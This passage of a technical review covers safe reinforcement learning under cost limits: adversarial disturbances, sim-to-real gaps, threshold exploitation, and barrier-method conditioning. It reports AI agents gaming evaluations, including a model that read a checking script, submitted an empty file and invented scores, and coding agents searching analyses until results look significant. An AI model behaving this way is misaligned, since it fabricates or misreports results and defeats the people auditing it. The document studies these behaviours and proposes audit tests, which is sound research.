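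Undisturbed reward fell more on other tasks, from 447 to 270 on Car-Circle and from 707 to 310 on Drone-Circle. Under the reward-raising adversary, which they had not trained against, these policies still exceeded the limit of 5 in every task but Car-Run. Their costs in those tasks were between 5.3 and 13.5, well below those of the ordinary policies.

Training with random noise did not protect against the worst case. On Car-Run, it cut the cost under noise from 16.7 to 1.0 but left the cost under either adversary at about 184.

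Another defence penalises the policy for changing its actions when its observations shift slightly, which should reduce L. In the same experiments, it lowered the Car-Run cost under the cost-raising adversary to 14 but left Ant-Run at 71, no better than before. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result, with a penalty of this kind lowering the cost and adversarial training protecting inconsistently. The two studies used different kinds of disturbance, so it is unclear which defence is better in general.

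Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, because the adversary must run throughout data collection. *TCRL* (2026) avoids running an adversary by training a network to estimate the worst-case cost directly. It handles disturbances that are correlated over time, such as the error of a slowly drifting sensor.

### When the real machine differs from the simulator

A policy can observe everything correctly and still break its limit if the machine responds differently from the one it trained on. Robust constrained reinforcement learning addresses this by requiring the cost limit to hold under every possibility in a set of dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) calls the subject relatively underexplored. Domain randomization, a simpler and more common method, trains one policy across many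 simulators that differ in settings such as friction and mass, and limits the average cost.

Yarden As, Chengrui Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, tested domain randomization on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. For the Go1, a step incurred a cost if any joint was in the outer quarter of its range. On both machines, policies that met the cost limit in simulation went well over it in reality. Again, the violations could not be detected from the Go1's reward, which fell about as much for these policies as for others that stayed within the limit.

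The same paper gives a bound that resembles the one for altered observations:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γ·K / (1 − γ)) · D.

D is the average distance between the next states that the simulated and real dynamics produce, and K measures how steeply future cost changes from one state to another. A policy that uses its full allowance in simulation has no margin left to cover the last term.

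An example in the paper shows that an arbitrarily small mismatch between simulation and reality can push a policy over its limit. An agent makes one choice and then stays in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the second gives neither. The more rewarding choice leads to the first state with probability 0.5 + ε in simulation and 0.5 + 2ε in reality. If the limit equals the simulated cost of that choice, training selects it, and the real cost exceeds the limit for any positive ε. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 50.49 and the real cost is 51.48. The real reward exceeds the predicted reward by the same amount.

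Simulation errors also affect policies systematically, because training favours any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour that exploits flaws in the simulator, as *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a robot that learned to move a body from a bed into a wheelchair. The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, so some policies pushed hard against it to help position the body, which would have tipped over a real wheelchair. The researchers solved this by enlarging the chair's simulated outline, so that the robot kept clear of the real chair.

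Training with a tighter limit was not enough on the real race car. Even with a simulated limit of zero, the cost fell but stayed too high, partly because training never found a policy that met that limit in simulation. Widening the range of throttle settings also failed in a simulated version of the test in which the training model left out tyre forces. On both robots, it worked to add a penalty to the cost wherever the randomised simulators disagreed about the next state. This makes the policy cautious where the simulation is least reliable, without slowing it everywhere. The strength of the penalty still has to suit the machine, and As and colleagues recommend refining it with tests on the real system.

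Training on changed dynamics also helped in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which limits the highest cost rather than the total. On a simulated cheetah, all the methods were safe during training, and the policy trained with perturbed dynamics stayed under its threshold when the researchers perturbed the dynamics again in testing. However, the test perturbation was smaller than the training one (1.5 against 2.0).

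Disturbances can also defeat safety filters, especially filters that intervene only at the last moment. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), an adversary pushed a simulated four-legged robot with forces of up to 50 newtons. The unfiltered policy stayed safe in 16% of runs. A least restrictive filter raised this to only 38%, because small errors in its learned estimate of the safe set left too little time to recover.

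### Slack and the cost of checking

A designer can also test a policy before using it, but the less slack the policy has, the harder its safety is to show. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, estimate a new policy's real cost from runs of an older policy known to be safe. They reweight those runs according to how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. The new policy replaces the old one only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is below the limit.

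The number of runs needed to confirm that a policy meets its limit depends on the slack, the margin between the policy and the limit. When the estimates are noisy, halving the slack roughly quadruples the data needed, and the expected amount of data grows without bound as the slack approaches zero. A policy exactly on its limit is feasible, but this test has almost no chance of confirming it. The designer can create some slack by training to a simulated limit below the real one, but the gap between the two limits must be larger than the simulator's error.

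Tangri and Calliess tried the test on three tasks with deliberately optimistic simulators, using a second simulated environment in place of the real one. They allowed a 10% total probability that at least one deployed policy would break the limit, and the method stayed within that allowance across 20 training runs per task. It also earned more reward than the other safe methods. Constrained Policy Optimization, which learned directly in the target environment without such a test, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that were over the limit.

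## Whether trained agents exploit thresholds

A policy whose cost is exactly at its limit may be doing only what its designer allowed. In the speed example, a vehicle that holds a steady 3 uses its full allowance, which is not a fault.

A policy can also benefit from errors in the estimated cost. If training estimates the vehicle's average speed as 3 when it is really 3.2, the vehicle earns a reward of 21.76 instead of 21 and breaks the limit undetected. A policy can also exploit how the cost is measured. Suppose roadside cameras record the speed on one step in ten, and the vehicle can tell where they are. It can drive at 3 past the cameras and at 5 everywhere else. Its recorded cost is 3, but its true average speed is 4.8 and its average reward is 24.6.

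Benefiting from errors and gaming the measure both count as threshold exploitation, because in each case the true risk exceeds what the designer meant to allow. Neither requires intention, because training makes high-scoring actions more likely whatever the reason for their scores. Both differ from a plain failure to enforce the limit, which is visible even in the training estimates.

| Explanation | Cost as estimated in training | Cost over many new episodes | Harm the designer wanted to limit |
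|---|---|---|---|
| Using up the allowance | At the limit | At the limit | As expected |
| Profiting from estimation errors | At the limit | Above the limit | Higher than expected |
| Gaming what the cost measures | At the limit | At the limit | Higher than expected |
| Failed enforcement | Above the limit | Above the limit | Higher than expected |

Exploitation is systematic only if errors consistently push the true cost past the limit across tasks and random seeds, and the overshoot moves with the limit when the designer changes it. For example, a policy with a true cost of 30 under a limit of 25 and 20 under a limit of 15 is responding to the limit but overshooting it by 5 each time, while a policy with a true cost of 30 under both limits is not responding to the limit.

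### The argument for systematic exploitation

Training raises reward as long as the estimated cost stays within the limit. A policy that exceeds the limit passes this check only if its cost is underestimated, and such policies tend to earn more reward than policies that comply. Training should therefore end at a policy whose true cost is over the limit, even if the estimates are right on average.

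In a small version of the speed example, the vehicle chooses between speeds of 2.8, 2.9, 3, 3.1 and 3.2. Each speed's estimated cost is either 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal probability and independently of the others. The vehicle picks the fastest speed with an estimated cost of at most 3. The chosen speed is over the limit three times in four and averages 3.11, although the errors average zero.

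The argument applies only if there is a tempting policy, so it does not apply to a speed limit of 6. The errors must also differ between the candidates. If all five estimates were too low or too high together, the vehicle would choose 3.2 and 2.8 equally often, and the average would be exactly 3.

The weakest premise is that an underestimate survives once training has settled on a policy. If training measures the chosen speed again, with a new error, the underestimate disappears. Training with an adaptive multiplier does this when the multiplier's updates use the measured cost of new episodes. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, the average final cost with the gradient-updated multiplier was above the limit in only four of 16 settings, which is hard to reconcile with a strong general bias towards violation.

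The argument is more convincing when the estimate comes from a cost critic, a neural network that predicts the future cost of an action. A critic's errors can persist from one update to the next, so the policy has time to adapt to them.

### How minimising a noisy cost makes it too low

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bias of this kind. When the multiplier is above zero, training moves the policy towards actions with low predicted cost. Suppose each prediction equals the true cost Q plus an error ε that averages zero. Then

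E[ min (Q + ε) ] ≤ min Q,

where the minimum is over the available actions. Picking the lowest prediction favours actions whose error happens to be negative.

If two actions have the same true cost, and each prediction is independently 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low with equal probability, the lower prediction is 0.5 too low three times in four and 0.5 too high once in four. On average, it is 0.25 too low. With ten such actions, the lowest prediction is almost 0.5 too low on average.

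The shortfall can then build up, because the critic is trained partly on its own predictions. Its target for one step is the immediate cost plus γ times the predicted cost from the next step on. If every step added a shortfall of 0.25, the total would approach 0.25γ/(1 − γ), or 24.75 for γ = 0.99. This is an extreme case, since a real policy is also trained for reward and does not always take the action with the lowest predicted cost.

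Reward predictions have the opposite bias, but it often does less harm because a reward critic is still useful if it ranks actions correctly, even when all its values are too high. Cost predictions must be accurate in absolute terms, since training compares them with a fixed limit. Wu and colleagues point out that a small error near the limit can move the multiplier in the wrong direction.

They measured the bias in SAC-Lag, which adds an adaptive multiplier to the standard method SAC. SAC is off-policy, so it learns from stored experience, much of it collected by earlier versions of the policy. This saves data but makes the critic less accurate for the current policy. They compared the critic's predictions with the average cost of 100 test episodes. On the two tasks shown, the predictions were far too low, and the policy did poorly at staying within its limit.

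Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found the same bias in Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and in a method with a PID multiplier (*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*). Across several environments, the critics' predictions were consistently lower than the true cost, with each estimate of the true cost based on 1,000 episodes. Both methods learn only from recent episodes, so stored experience can't be the whole explanation.

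However, a biased critic does not by itself determine whether a policy trained with these methods exceeds its limit. CPO can measure the current policy's expected cost from episodes, and it adds the critic's prediction of how an update will change that cost. The critic may make a bad update look safe, but the next batch of episodes should show the higher cost. This would produce frequent violations during training without necessarily leaving the final policy over its limit.

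Wu and colleagues correct the bias by training several critics on the same data from different starting weights. They replace the single prediction with

average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions.

If three critics predict costs of 22, 24 and 26, the corrected value is 24.8 for k = 0.5 and 27.3 for k = 2, so the policy meets a limit of 25 only with the smaller k. With k = 0, violations rose significantly, and on two tasks the policy never settled within its limit. Setting k too high reduced the reward.

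They combine this with the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared distance from the limit. The penalty steadies the policy, so new data come from a narrower range of behaviour and the critics' estimates differ less. This reduces the extra caution without any change to k, and the training cost moves closer to the limit.

Critics can all be wrong even when they agree. On one task with rare costs, the critics had seen too few costs early in training to learn from, so even the corrected prediction did not overestimate the cost. The correction also left many violations in a real advertising system with 47,244 advertisers, where each advertiser's return on its spending had to meet a target. In the last of four weeks, the method missed 17.3% of these targets, while four other methods missed 19.5% to 23.1%.

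Gao and colleagues use a different correction, called MICE, which stores unsafe states from recent training and adds a cost to states that resemble them. This reduced the bias to nearly zero and made violations much rarer. They also tried a simpler remedy, training two critics and using the higher prediction. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, because the critics' errors remained correlated.

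Adding extra cost works like lowering the limit, so it would reduce violations even if bias had nothing to do with them. The paper's bound on the worst violation falls by exactly the expected extra cost. But Gao and colleagues also replaced the learned extra cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Reward fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3, so where the extra cost is added seems to matter as well as its size.

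MICE also adapted when the limit on a navigation task was set to 0, 15 and 25. This test was run only with the correction in place, so whether an uncorrected method's excess follows its limit is still an open question. There is good evidence of a bias in one direction, at least for methods that rely heavily on critics.

### Offsetting across episodes

An average can hide harm in individual episodes even when every estimate is exact. Suppose a policy is limited to an average of 5 unsafe steps per 50-step episode. Over ten episodes, it meets that limit exactly if every episode has five isolated unsafe steps, or if nine episodes have none and one is unsafe throughout.

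*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), a measure that separates long violations from brief ones. For each episode, it divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. It then takes the highest value in each batch of episodes and averages these values over one third of training. The reported figures use only the worst tenth of batches.

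Five algorithms were tested on a simple task, Circle2D. An agent starts beside a circular forbidden area and earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre. Each step in the area has a cost of 1, an episode lasts at most 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. The table gives results for the hardest version, averaged over three seeds. TRPO-Lag and SAC-Lag use adaptive multipliers, SAC-LB uses a smoothed barrier penalty, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes.

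| Algorithm | Cost per step during training | EMCC, last third of training | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 0.21 | 0.19 | −4.41 | 9.00 |
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.20 | −19.22 | 8.28 |
| SAC-Lag | 0.19 | 0.47 | −14.10 | 6.29 |
| SAC-LB | 0.11 | 0.56 | −14.02 | 0 |
| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.50 | −15.40 | 0.01 |

CPO and WCSAC had the same cost per step, but late in training CPO's worst violations lasted about 10 steps and WCSAC's about 25. The comparison is biased in WCSAC's favour, because the measure takes the highest value in each batch, and WCSAC's batches contained one episode while CPO's contained ten.

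These long violations occurred during training, and WCSAC's final policy had almost no cost. So the result shows that an average can hide severe violations, but not that a trained policy exploits the average.

A low EMCC can also be misleading. TRPO-Lag had the lowest value in the table because it learned to take the shortest route through the forbidden area. Its final cost was well over the limit, and its reward of −4.41 was far above the −11 to −12 that the best feasible policy can achieve. An auditor therefore needs both EMCC and the total cost.

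Total cost is also unreliable when episodes can end early. On a hopping robot, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB in the first third of training, but its episodes were much shorter. Its worst violations were longer relative to episode length (0.85 against 0.76). Eckel and colleagues warn that agents might learn to end episodes early, which would clearly be gaming the measure, but their results do not show that any agent did this to lower its total cost.

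### Offsetting across prompts

A language model trained under a limit on average harm can offset unsafe answers to some prompts with safe answers to others. AI companies fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each answer. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a separate cost model for harm, which gives unsafe answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one. The original aim was to keep the cost of every answer at or below zero, but that is hard to guarantee, so the method limits the average cost instead and enforces the limit with an adaptive multiplier.

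When a safety limit applies to average cost, safe answers can offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem safety compensation. In its example, a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero even though its second answer is unsafe.

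The multiplier λ links the two prompts because it applies the same weight to cost on both. Very safe answers to harmless prompts lower the average cost, so λ falls. Training then favors an unsafe answer to another prompt whenever its extra helpfulness exceeds λ times its extra cost. With λ = 0.1, for example, 1 more unit of helpfulness outweighs 5 more units of cost. Negative costs make this worse than in most robot tasks, where an episode's cost cannot fall below zero.

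Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Fine-tuning it under that limit did not make it safer. The experiment shows that safe answers can offset unsafe ones under an average limit, but not that training causes this, because the model was unsafe from the start.

Their remedy, RePO, counts negative costs as zero before averaging. In the example, this changes the average from −2.5 to +2.5, which breaks the limit. Training then optimises only helpfulness on prompts with safe answers and penalises cost on the rest. The number of unsafe answers fell. But the new limit is zero and the average can no longer be negative, so no policy can be strictly below the limit, as strict feasibility requires.

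Other methods change the limit in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds one. This helps with estimation errors but does not by itself prevent offsetting if the limit still applies to an average. A later method, RAD, constrains the distribution of costs rather than just the mean, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

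### Language-model agents with a numerical limit

A language-model agent uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 give such agents a numerical limit and measure what they do near it. The closest evidence concerns spending budgets and statistical significance, not safety limits.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict during a task how much more of their budget they would need, and to raise an alert if they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. More capable agents were only somewhat better at this (correlation about 0.35). This bias is a forecasting error, not a way of getting round the budget.

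Overspending often has a more ordinary cause, which is missing enforcement in the software around the agent. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, and treats them as enforcement problems. Even good enforcement allows some excess because, as *Agent Contracts* (2026) explains, the software receives a model call's count of tokens, or units of text, only when the call ends. It can then block the next call, but it's too late to keep the current one within budget. Telling the agent its remaining budget helps only if the agent stays within it.

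The most direct evidence of threshold-seeking comes from data analysis. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is at most 0.05, which happens in 5% of valid tests when there is no real effect. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data with no effects and asked for a compelling finding. The rate at which the agents reported significant results ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98%, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

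Searching through many noisy results is enough to produce such rates. An agent that ran 15 independent tests and reported the best one would find significance 54% of the time, and one that ran 41 would find it 88% of the time. Choosing the action with the lowest noisy cost has the same effect. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses, but this did not solve the problem because the set of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data.

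The request for a compelling finding probably accounts for part of the effect. Users also encourage this in practice. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an agent working on a company's A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, in some sessions recommended removing days with unfavourable results. One user had asked whether any valid reasons could justify dropping a date.

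### Reward hacking without a limit

There is much more evidence on reward hacking in general, where an agent earns a high score by exploiting the evaluation instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that contained shortcuts. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. Their post-training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

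In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the checking script and saw that the script tested only whether a model file existed and whether the report contained three numbers. It then submitted an empty file and invented scores. The agent gamed the check, but the run involved no limit, so it is weak evidence of how the agent would treat a cost limit.

Exploit rates depend on the available opportunities as well as on the agent. When Thaman removed some of the shortcuts, exploit rates fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without reducing task success. However, models with exploit rates near zero on standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions, so a low rate on easy tasks is only weak evidence that a model will behave the same way on harder ones.

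Agents can also cause harm that nobody has measured. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, an older model, revise tweets repeatedly to increase engagement, and toxicity rose in 76% of runs. The experiment set no limit on toxicity, so the agent had no threshold to exploit.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of how measures diverge from their targets. They caution that well-known cases of frontier models exploiting their tests do not show how common the behaviour is, and that a symptom does not identify its cause. Likewise, finding a policy just under its limit does not show why it is there.

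### Agents that err on the side of caution

Many policies trained under a limit leave much of their allowance unused, which would be rare if exploitation were the normal result of such training. On Circle2D, the final policies of SAC-LB and WCSAC had costs of almost zero under a limit of 5, and earned less reward than the best feasible policy. Eckel and colleagues describe WCSAC's policy as safe but very conservative. Some of the policies that Spoor and colleagues trained with fixed multipliers also had costs far below their limits.

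Peng and colleagues note that fine-tuning a language model under an average limit can make some answers overly restrictive while leaving others unsafe. An average close to the limit may therefore conceal both problems.

Coding agents do not always seek out statistically significant results. *Inference After Coding Agents* gave agents data from a well-known study of minimum wages and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when that analysis looked favourable, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis.

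*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) told two agents to choose the defensible analysis whose result was closest to a given hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with fully overlapping confidence intervals. The instruction affected the first agent's verdict more than its estimates. Agents thus differ in whether they exploit a threshold, and the same agent may behave differently under another prompt.

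### Tests an auditor can run

The most direct test is to compare a policy's estimated cost with its true cost. The auditor freezes the policy, runs it for many episodes, and compares the average cost with both the training estimate and the limit. The comparison must use the same discounting and starting states as the estimate. The episodes must be new, because if a developer has already used them to pick the best of several trained policies, the chosen policy's measured cost is probably too low, for the same reason as in the five-speed example.

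It takes many episodes to tell whether a policy's average cost is slightly above or slightly below the limit. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 25, the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of 2.5, and the average of 1,000 has a standard error of 0.8. With a limit of 25, a test of 100 episodes could easily miss a true average cost of 27.

Moving the limit and retraining the agent exposes failed enforcement and can also expose exploitation. The auditor should try at least three limits, with several seeds each. If the true cost moves with the limit but stays above it by a similar amount, estimation error is a likely cause. If the recorded cost moves with the limit but the actual harm does not, this suggests that the policy is exploiting the measure.

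To check for gaming directly, the auditor needs a measurement that the policy did not train against. In the camera example, a few hidden cameras would reveal the higher speed between the visible ones. Thaman similarly recomputes the correct answers outside the agent's reach. To detect offsetting, the auditor can report the usual average along with the share of unsafe answers or episodes, the average cost with negative values set to zero, and the longest violation.

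Another possible sign of exploitation is that outcomes cluster just below the limit, with few just above it. Clustering shows that the threshold affects behaviour, but a careful driver who stays slightly under the limit would produce the same pattern. The pattern suggests exploitation only if the cases just below the limit are more harmful than their recorded cost implies.

An agent can exploit a threshold without its results clustering near it. If an agent stops testing at the first p-value below 0.05, the distribution of its reported p-values drops sharply at 0.05, but if it runs many tests and reports the smallest p-value, the reported values cluster near zero with no visible break at 0.05. When a limit applies to an average, individual episodes may not cluster near the limit either, so the auditor should look at the averages of many separately trained policies.

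An auditor can also test language-model agents by resetting them and running them again. Gunsilius and colleagues take the analysis code an agent has produced and run it on many subsamples of the data. They then replay the agent on these subsamples and record how often it chooses the same analysis. Their main measure is the agent's rate of choosing that analysis when the result looks at least as favourable as the original, divided by its overall rate of choosing it. A ratio of 1 means that the result did not influence the choice.

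By Bayes' rule, multiplying the reported p-value by this ratio corrects for the selection. With a ratio of 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. The test requires many agent runs, but it does not depend on the agent's own account of its choices, which is useful because some agents selected strongly while claiming not to.

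## Ill-conditioning and exploding gradients near the limit

Training becomes harder near a safety limit, especially when a barrier penalty keeps the policy inside it. The penalty is almost flat far from the limit and very steep close to it, so its gradient changes enormously over a short distance. This causes two problems that are easy to confuse, ill-conditioning and exploding gradients.

An objective is ill-conditioned when its curvature is much larger in some directions than in others. The curvature in a direction is the rate at which the gradient changes as the policy moves that way, and the condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. When the condition number is high, a step small enough for the most curved direction is far too small for the flattest one. A gradient explodes when it is so large at some point that one update moves the policy a long way. Either problem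 can occur without the other. An objective can be ill-conditioned at its peak, where the gradient is zero, and a gradient can explode in a problem with a single variable, where there is only one curvature.

### Both problems in the speed example

To compare two curvatures, the speed example needs a second variable. Suppose the reward also falls by y², where y is the vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, while the cost is still the speed alone. With a log barrier of strength m, training maximises

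F(v, y) = 10v − v² − y² + m·log(3 − v).

The slack is s = 3 − v. The gradient is 4 + 2s − m/s in the speed direction and −2y in the lane direction. The curvatures in these directions have magnitudes 2 + m/s² and 2, respectively.

Setting the gradient to zero gives y = 0 and s = √(1 + m/2) − 1, which is close to m/4 when m is small. The condition number at this optimum is 1 + m/(2s²), or roughly 8/m. The last column of the table gives the largest fixed step size at which gradient updates converge to the optimum.

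| Barrier strength m | Slack at the optimum | Reward | Condition number | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 | 20.05 | 11 | 0.092 |
| 0.1 | 0.0247 | 20.90 | 83 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 20.99 | 803 | 0.0012 |
| 0.001 | 0.00025 | 20.999 | 8,003 | 0.00012 |

Weakening the barrier tenfold cuts the lost reward about tenfold but worsens the conditioning by about the same factor. With m = 0.01 and a step size of 0.001, the vehicle needs about 350 updates to halve its distance from the centre of the lane. Without the barrier, a step size of 0.5 would centre it in one update.

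The gradient explodes when the vehicle gets closer to the limit than the optimum is. At a tenth of the optimal slack, with m = 0.01, the barrier's gradient is 40 and the reward gradient is 4, so an update with a step size of 0.01 cuts the speed by 0.36, to 2.64. The vehicle then speeds up for eight updates, and the ninth takes it to 3.02, where the logarithm is undefined.

Capping the gradient would shorten the jump without changing the condition number. Measuring speed in different units could equalize the two curvatures at the optimum, but the gradient would still grow without bound near the limit.

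### Why classical optimisation can live with it

Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, so it does not need one step size to suit every direction. In the speed example, it centres the vehicle in its lane in one step, whatever the condition number. It moves the speed by only 0.0002 from the point where the ordinary update jumped back by 0.36. This small step nearly doubles the slack, and after six such steps the slack is almost exactly right.

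However, Newton's method solves a system of linear equations to find each step, and ill-conditioning can magnify the rounding errors in the solution. Forsgren, Gill and Wright (2002), in *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization*, recount how this worry helped drive barrier methods out of use. In the late 1960s, Lootsma and Murray independently showed that a barrier function's curvature matrix becomes increasingly ill-conditioned as the method approaches the solution, and almost all mainstream researchers lost interest. Barrier methods returned after 1984, when Karmarkar announced a fast algorithm for linear problems that proved to be formally equivalent to a barrier method.

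*Ill-Conditioning and Computational Error in Interior Methods for Nonlinear Programming* (1998), by Margaret Wright, who co-wrote the survey, examines the rounding errors. The survey concludes that the ill-conditioning does no harm under conditions that almost always hold in practice.

The ill-conditioning is highly structured, which helps explain this. The very large curvatures belong to directions that change the active constraints. In the speed example, the curvature matrix is diagonal, with entries 1,606 and 2. A computer divides each component of the gradient by the corresponding diagonal entry, and both results are accurate to about sixteen digits.

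Most problems mix the directions, which makes the analysis harder, but the conclusion is similar. In *Stability of Linear-Equations Solvers in Interior-Point Methods* (1995), Stephen Wright studied primal-dual methods, which update the solution and the multipliers together. The equations became increasingly ill-conditioned in the later stages, yet the computed steps were often accurate enough to be useful. In *Effects of Finite-Precision Arithmetic on Interior-Point Methods for Nonlinear Programming* (2001), he showed that rounding errors do little harm in nonlinear problems too, if the method keeps its intermediate solutions well centred and close to feasible.

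Forsgren and colleagues do consider classical barrier methods inefficient, but for other reasons. The speed example shows one of them. Suppose the vehicle is at a speed of 2.975, the optimum for m = 0.1, and the designer lowers m to 0.01. The next Newton step goes to 3.17, well over the limit.

These results offer little reassurance about policy gradient methods. Most of these methods are first-order, meaning they follow the gradient without dividing by the curvature, so a high condition number directly increases the number of updates they need. Their errors are also far larger than rounding errors, which affect roughly the sixteenth digit of a number. An estimate from a few hundred episodes can be wrong in the first digit.

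Some policy methods use curvature, but they usually solve the resulting equations approximately, with an iterative procedure called conjugate gradients. Ill-conditioning can slow this procedure down. Gould therefore transformed the equations first to isolate the main cause of the ill-conditioning (*Iterative methods for ill-conditioned linear systems from optimization*, 1999).

### Dividing by an estimated slack

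A barrier pushes the policy away from the limit with a force of m/s, and training has to estimate s from a sample of episodes. If the estimate is off by e, the computed force is

m/(s + e) ≈ m/s − m·e/s² + m·e²/s³.

The middle term is random error, which grows as 1/s². The last term is never negative, so the barrier pushes too hard on average. The table shows this for m = 0.01 when the estimated slack is 0.0005 too low or too high with equal probability.

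| True slack | True force | Force if the estimate is low | Force if the estimate is high | Average force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 0.0010 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.0006 | 16.7 | 100.0 | 9.1 | 54.5 |

At a true slack of 0.0004, the low estimate is negative. The formula then gives a force of −100, which pushes the vehicle over the limit.

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) analyse this estimator in general in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The estimator is biased even when the estimates of the slack and the gradients are each unbiased, and it can be heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are not especially rare.

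More data reduces the error, but the amount required rises steeply as the slack s shrinks. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prove that a number of episodes proportional to 1/s⁴ is enough to estimate the barrier gradient to a given accuracy. Halving the slack multiplies this number by 16, compared with roughly 4 for the data in the safety test of Tangri and Calliess.

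### A fixed barrier and its bias

IPO, the barrier method of Liu and colleagues, adds this term to the objective of PPO:

log(d − C(π)) / t.

The parameter t acts as a temperature, and 1/t is the barrier strength m. The method replaces a hard limit with a smooth penalty that any first-order optimiser can handle, and more limits can be included by adding more penalty terms. Liu and colleagues show that stopping short of the limit loses at most 1/t per constraint. In the speed example with t = 100, the bound is 0.01 and the actual loss is 0.00999.

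The proof assumes that any point where the gradient is zero optimizes the Lagrangian. This is true for convex problems but not for neural networks in general, so the bound is more a guide to choosing t than a guarantee.

In their experiments, a larger t gave higher reward and cost but slower convergence, which fits the rising condition number. Because reward and cost both rise with t, a designer can find a suitable t by binary search.

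On three simulated robot tasks with ten seeds each, IPO earned more reward than Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) with lower constraint values, though CPO converged faster. In one task, a robot collects apples and should avoid bombs. Liu and colleagues then loosened this task's limit to an average of one bomb per episode, which was loose enough that both methods earned nearly as much reward as their unconstrained versions. CPO's average rose from about 0.8 bombs to the permitted 1, while IPO's fell to about 0.25.

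A fixed barrier pushes the policy away from the limit even when the limit is not active. This did no harm in the bomb task, where avoiding bombs barely reduced reward. In the speed example with a limit of 6, a barrier with m = 1 slows the vehicle from 5 to 4.63 and lowers reward by 0.13, with no benefit under the stated limit.

IPO also does not fix the exploding gradient, because its learning rate does not depend on the slack. The designer has to choose a rate low enough for the steepest region the policy will enter.

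### Steps that shrink with the slack

LB-SGD, the method of Usmanova and colleagues, keeps the fixed barrier and changes the step size. For one constraint, the step size is the smaller of

s / ((2|a| + √(sM))·‖g‖) and 1 / (M₀ + 10mM/s + 8ma²/s²).

Here g is the estimated barrier gradient, a is the rate at which the cost changes along g, and M and M₀ bound the curvatures of the cost and the objective. The first expression ensures that no update uses more than half the remaining slack. The second keeps the step within the region where the barrier's gradient is still reliable. To allow for noise, the method uses cautious estimates, a lower one for s and an upper one for a.

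This keeps the exploding gradient from causing an oversized update. At a slack of 0.00025 in the speed example, the update moves the speed back by about 0.00003 instead of 0.36. Usmanova and colleagues prove that, given a safe starting point and known bounds on curvature and noise, every policy tried during training is feasible with whatever probability the designer chooses.

Training would stall if the cautious estimate of the slack reached zero, because the step size would also become zero. Usmanova and colleagues rule this out by proving that the barrier keeps the slack above a constant times m. The constant shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints, so the guarantee is much weaker when there are many.

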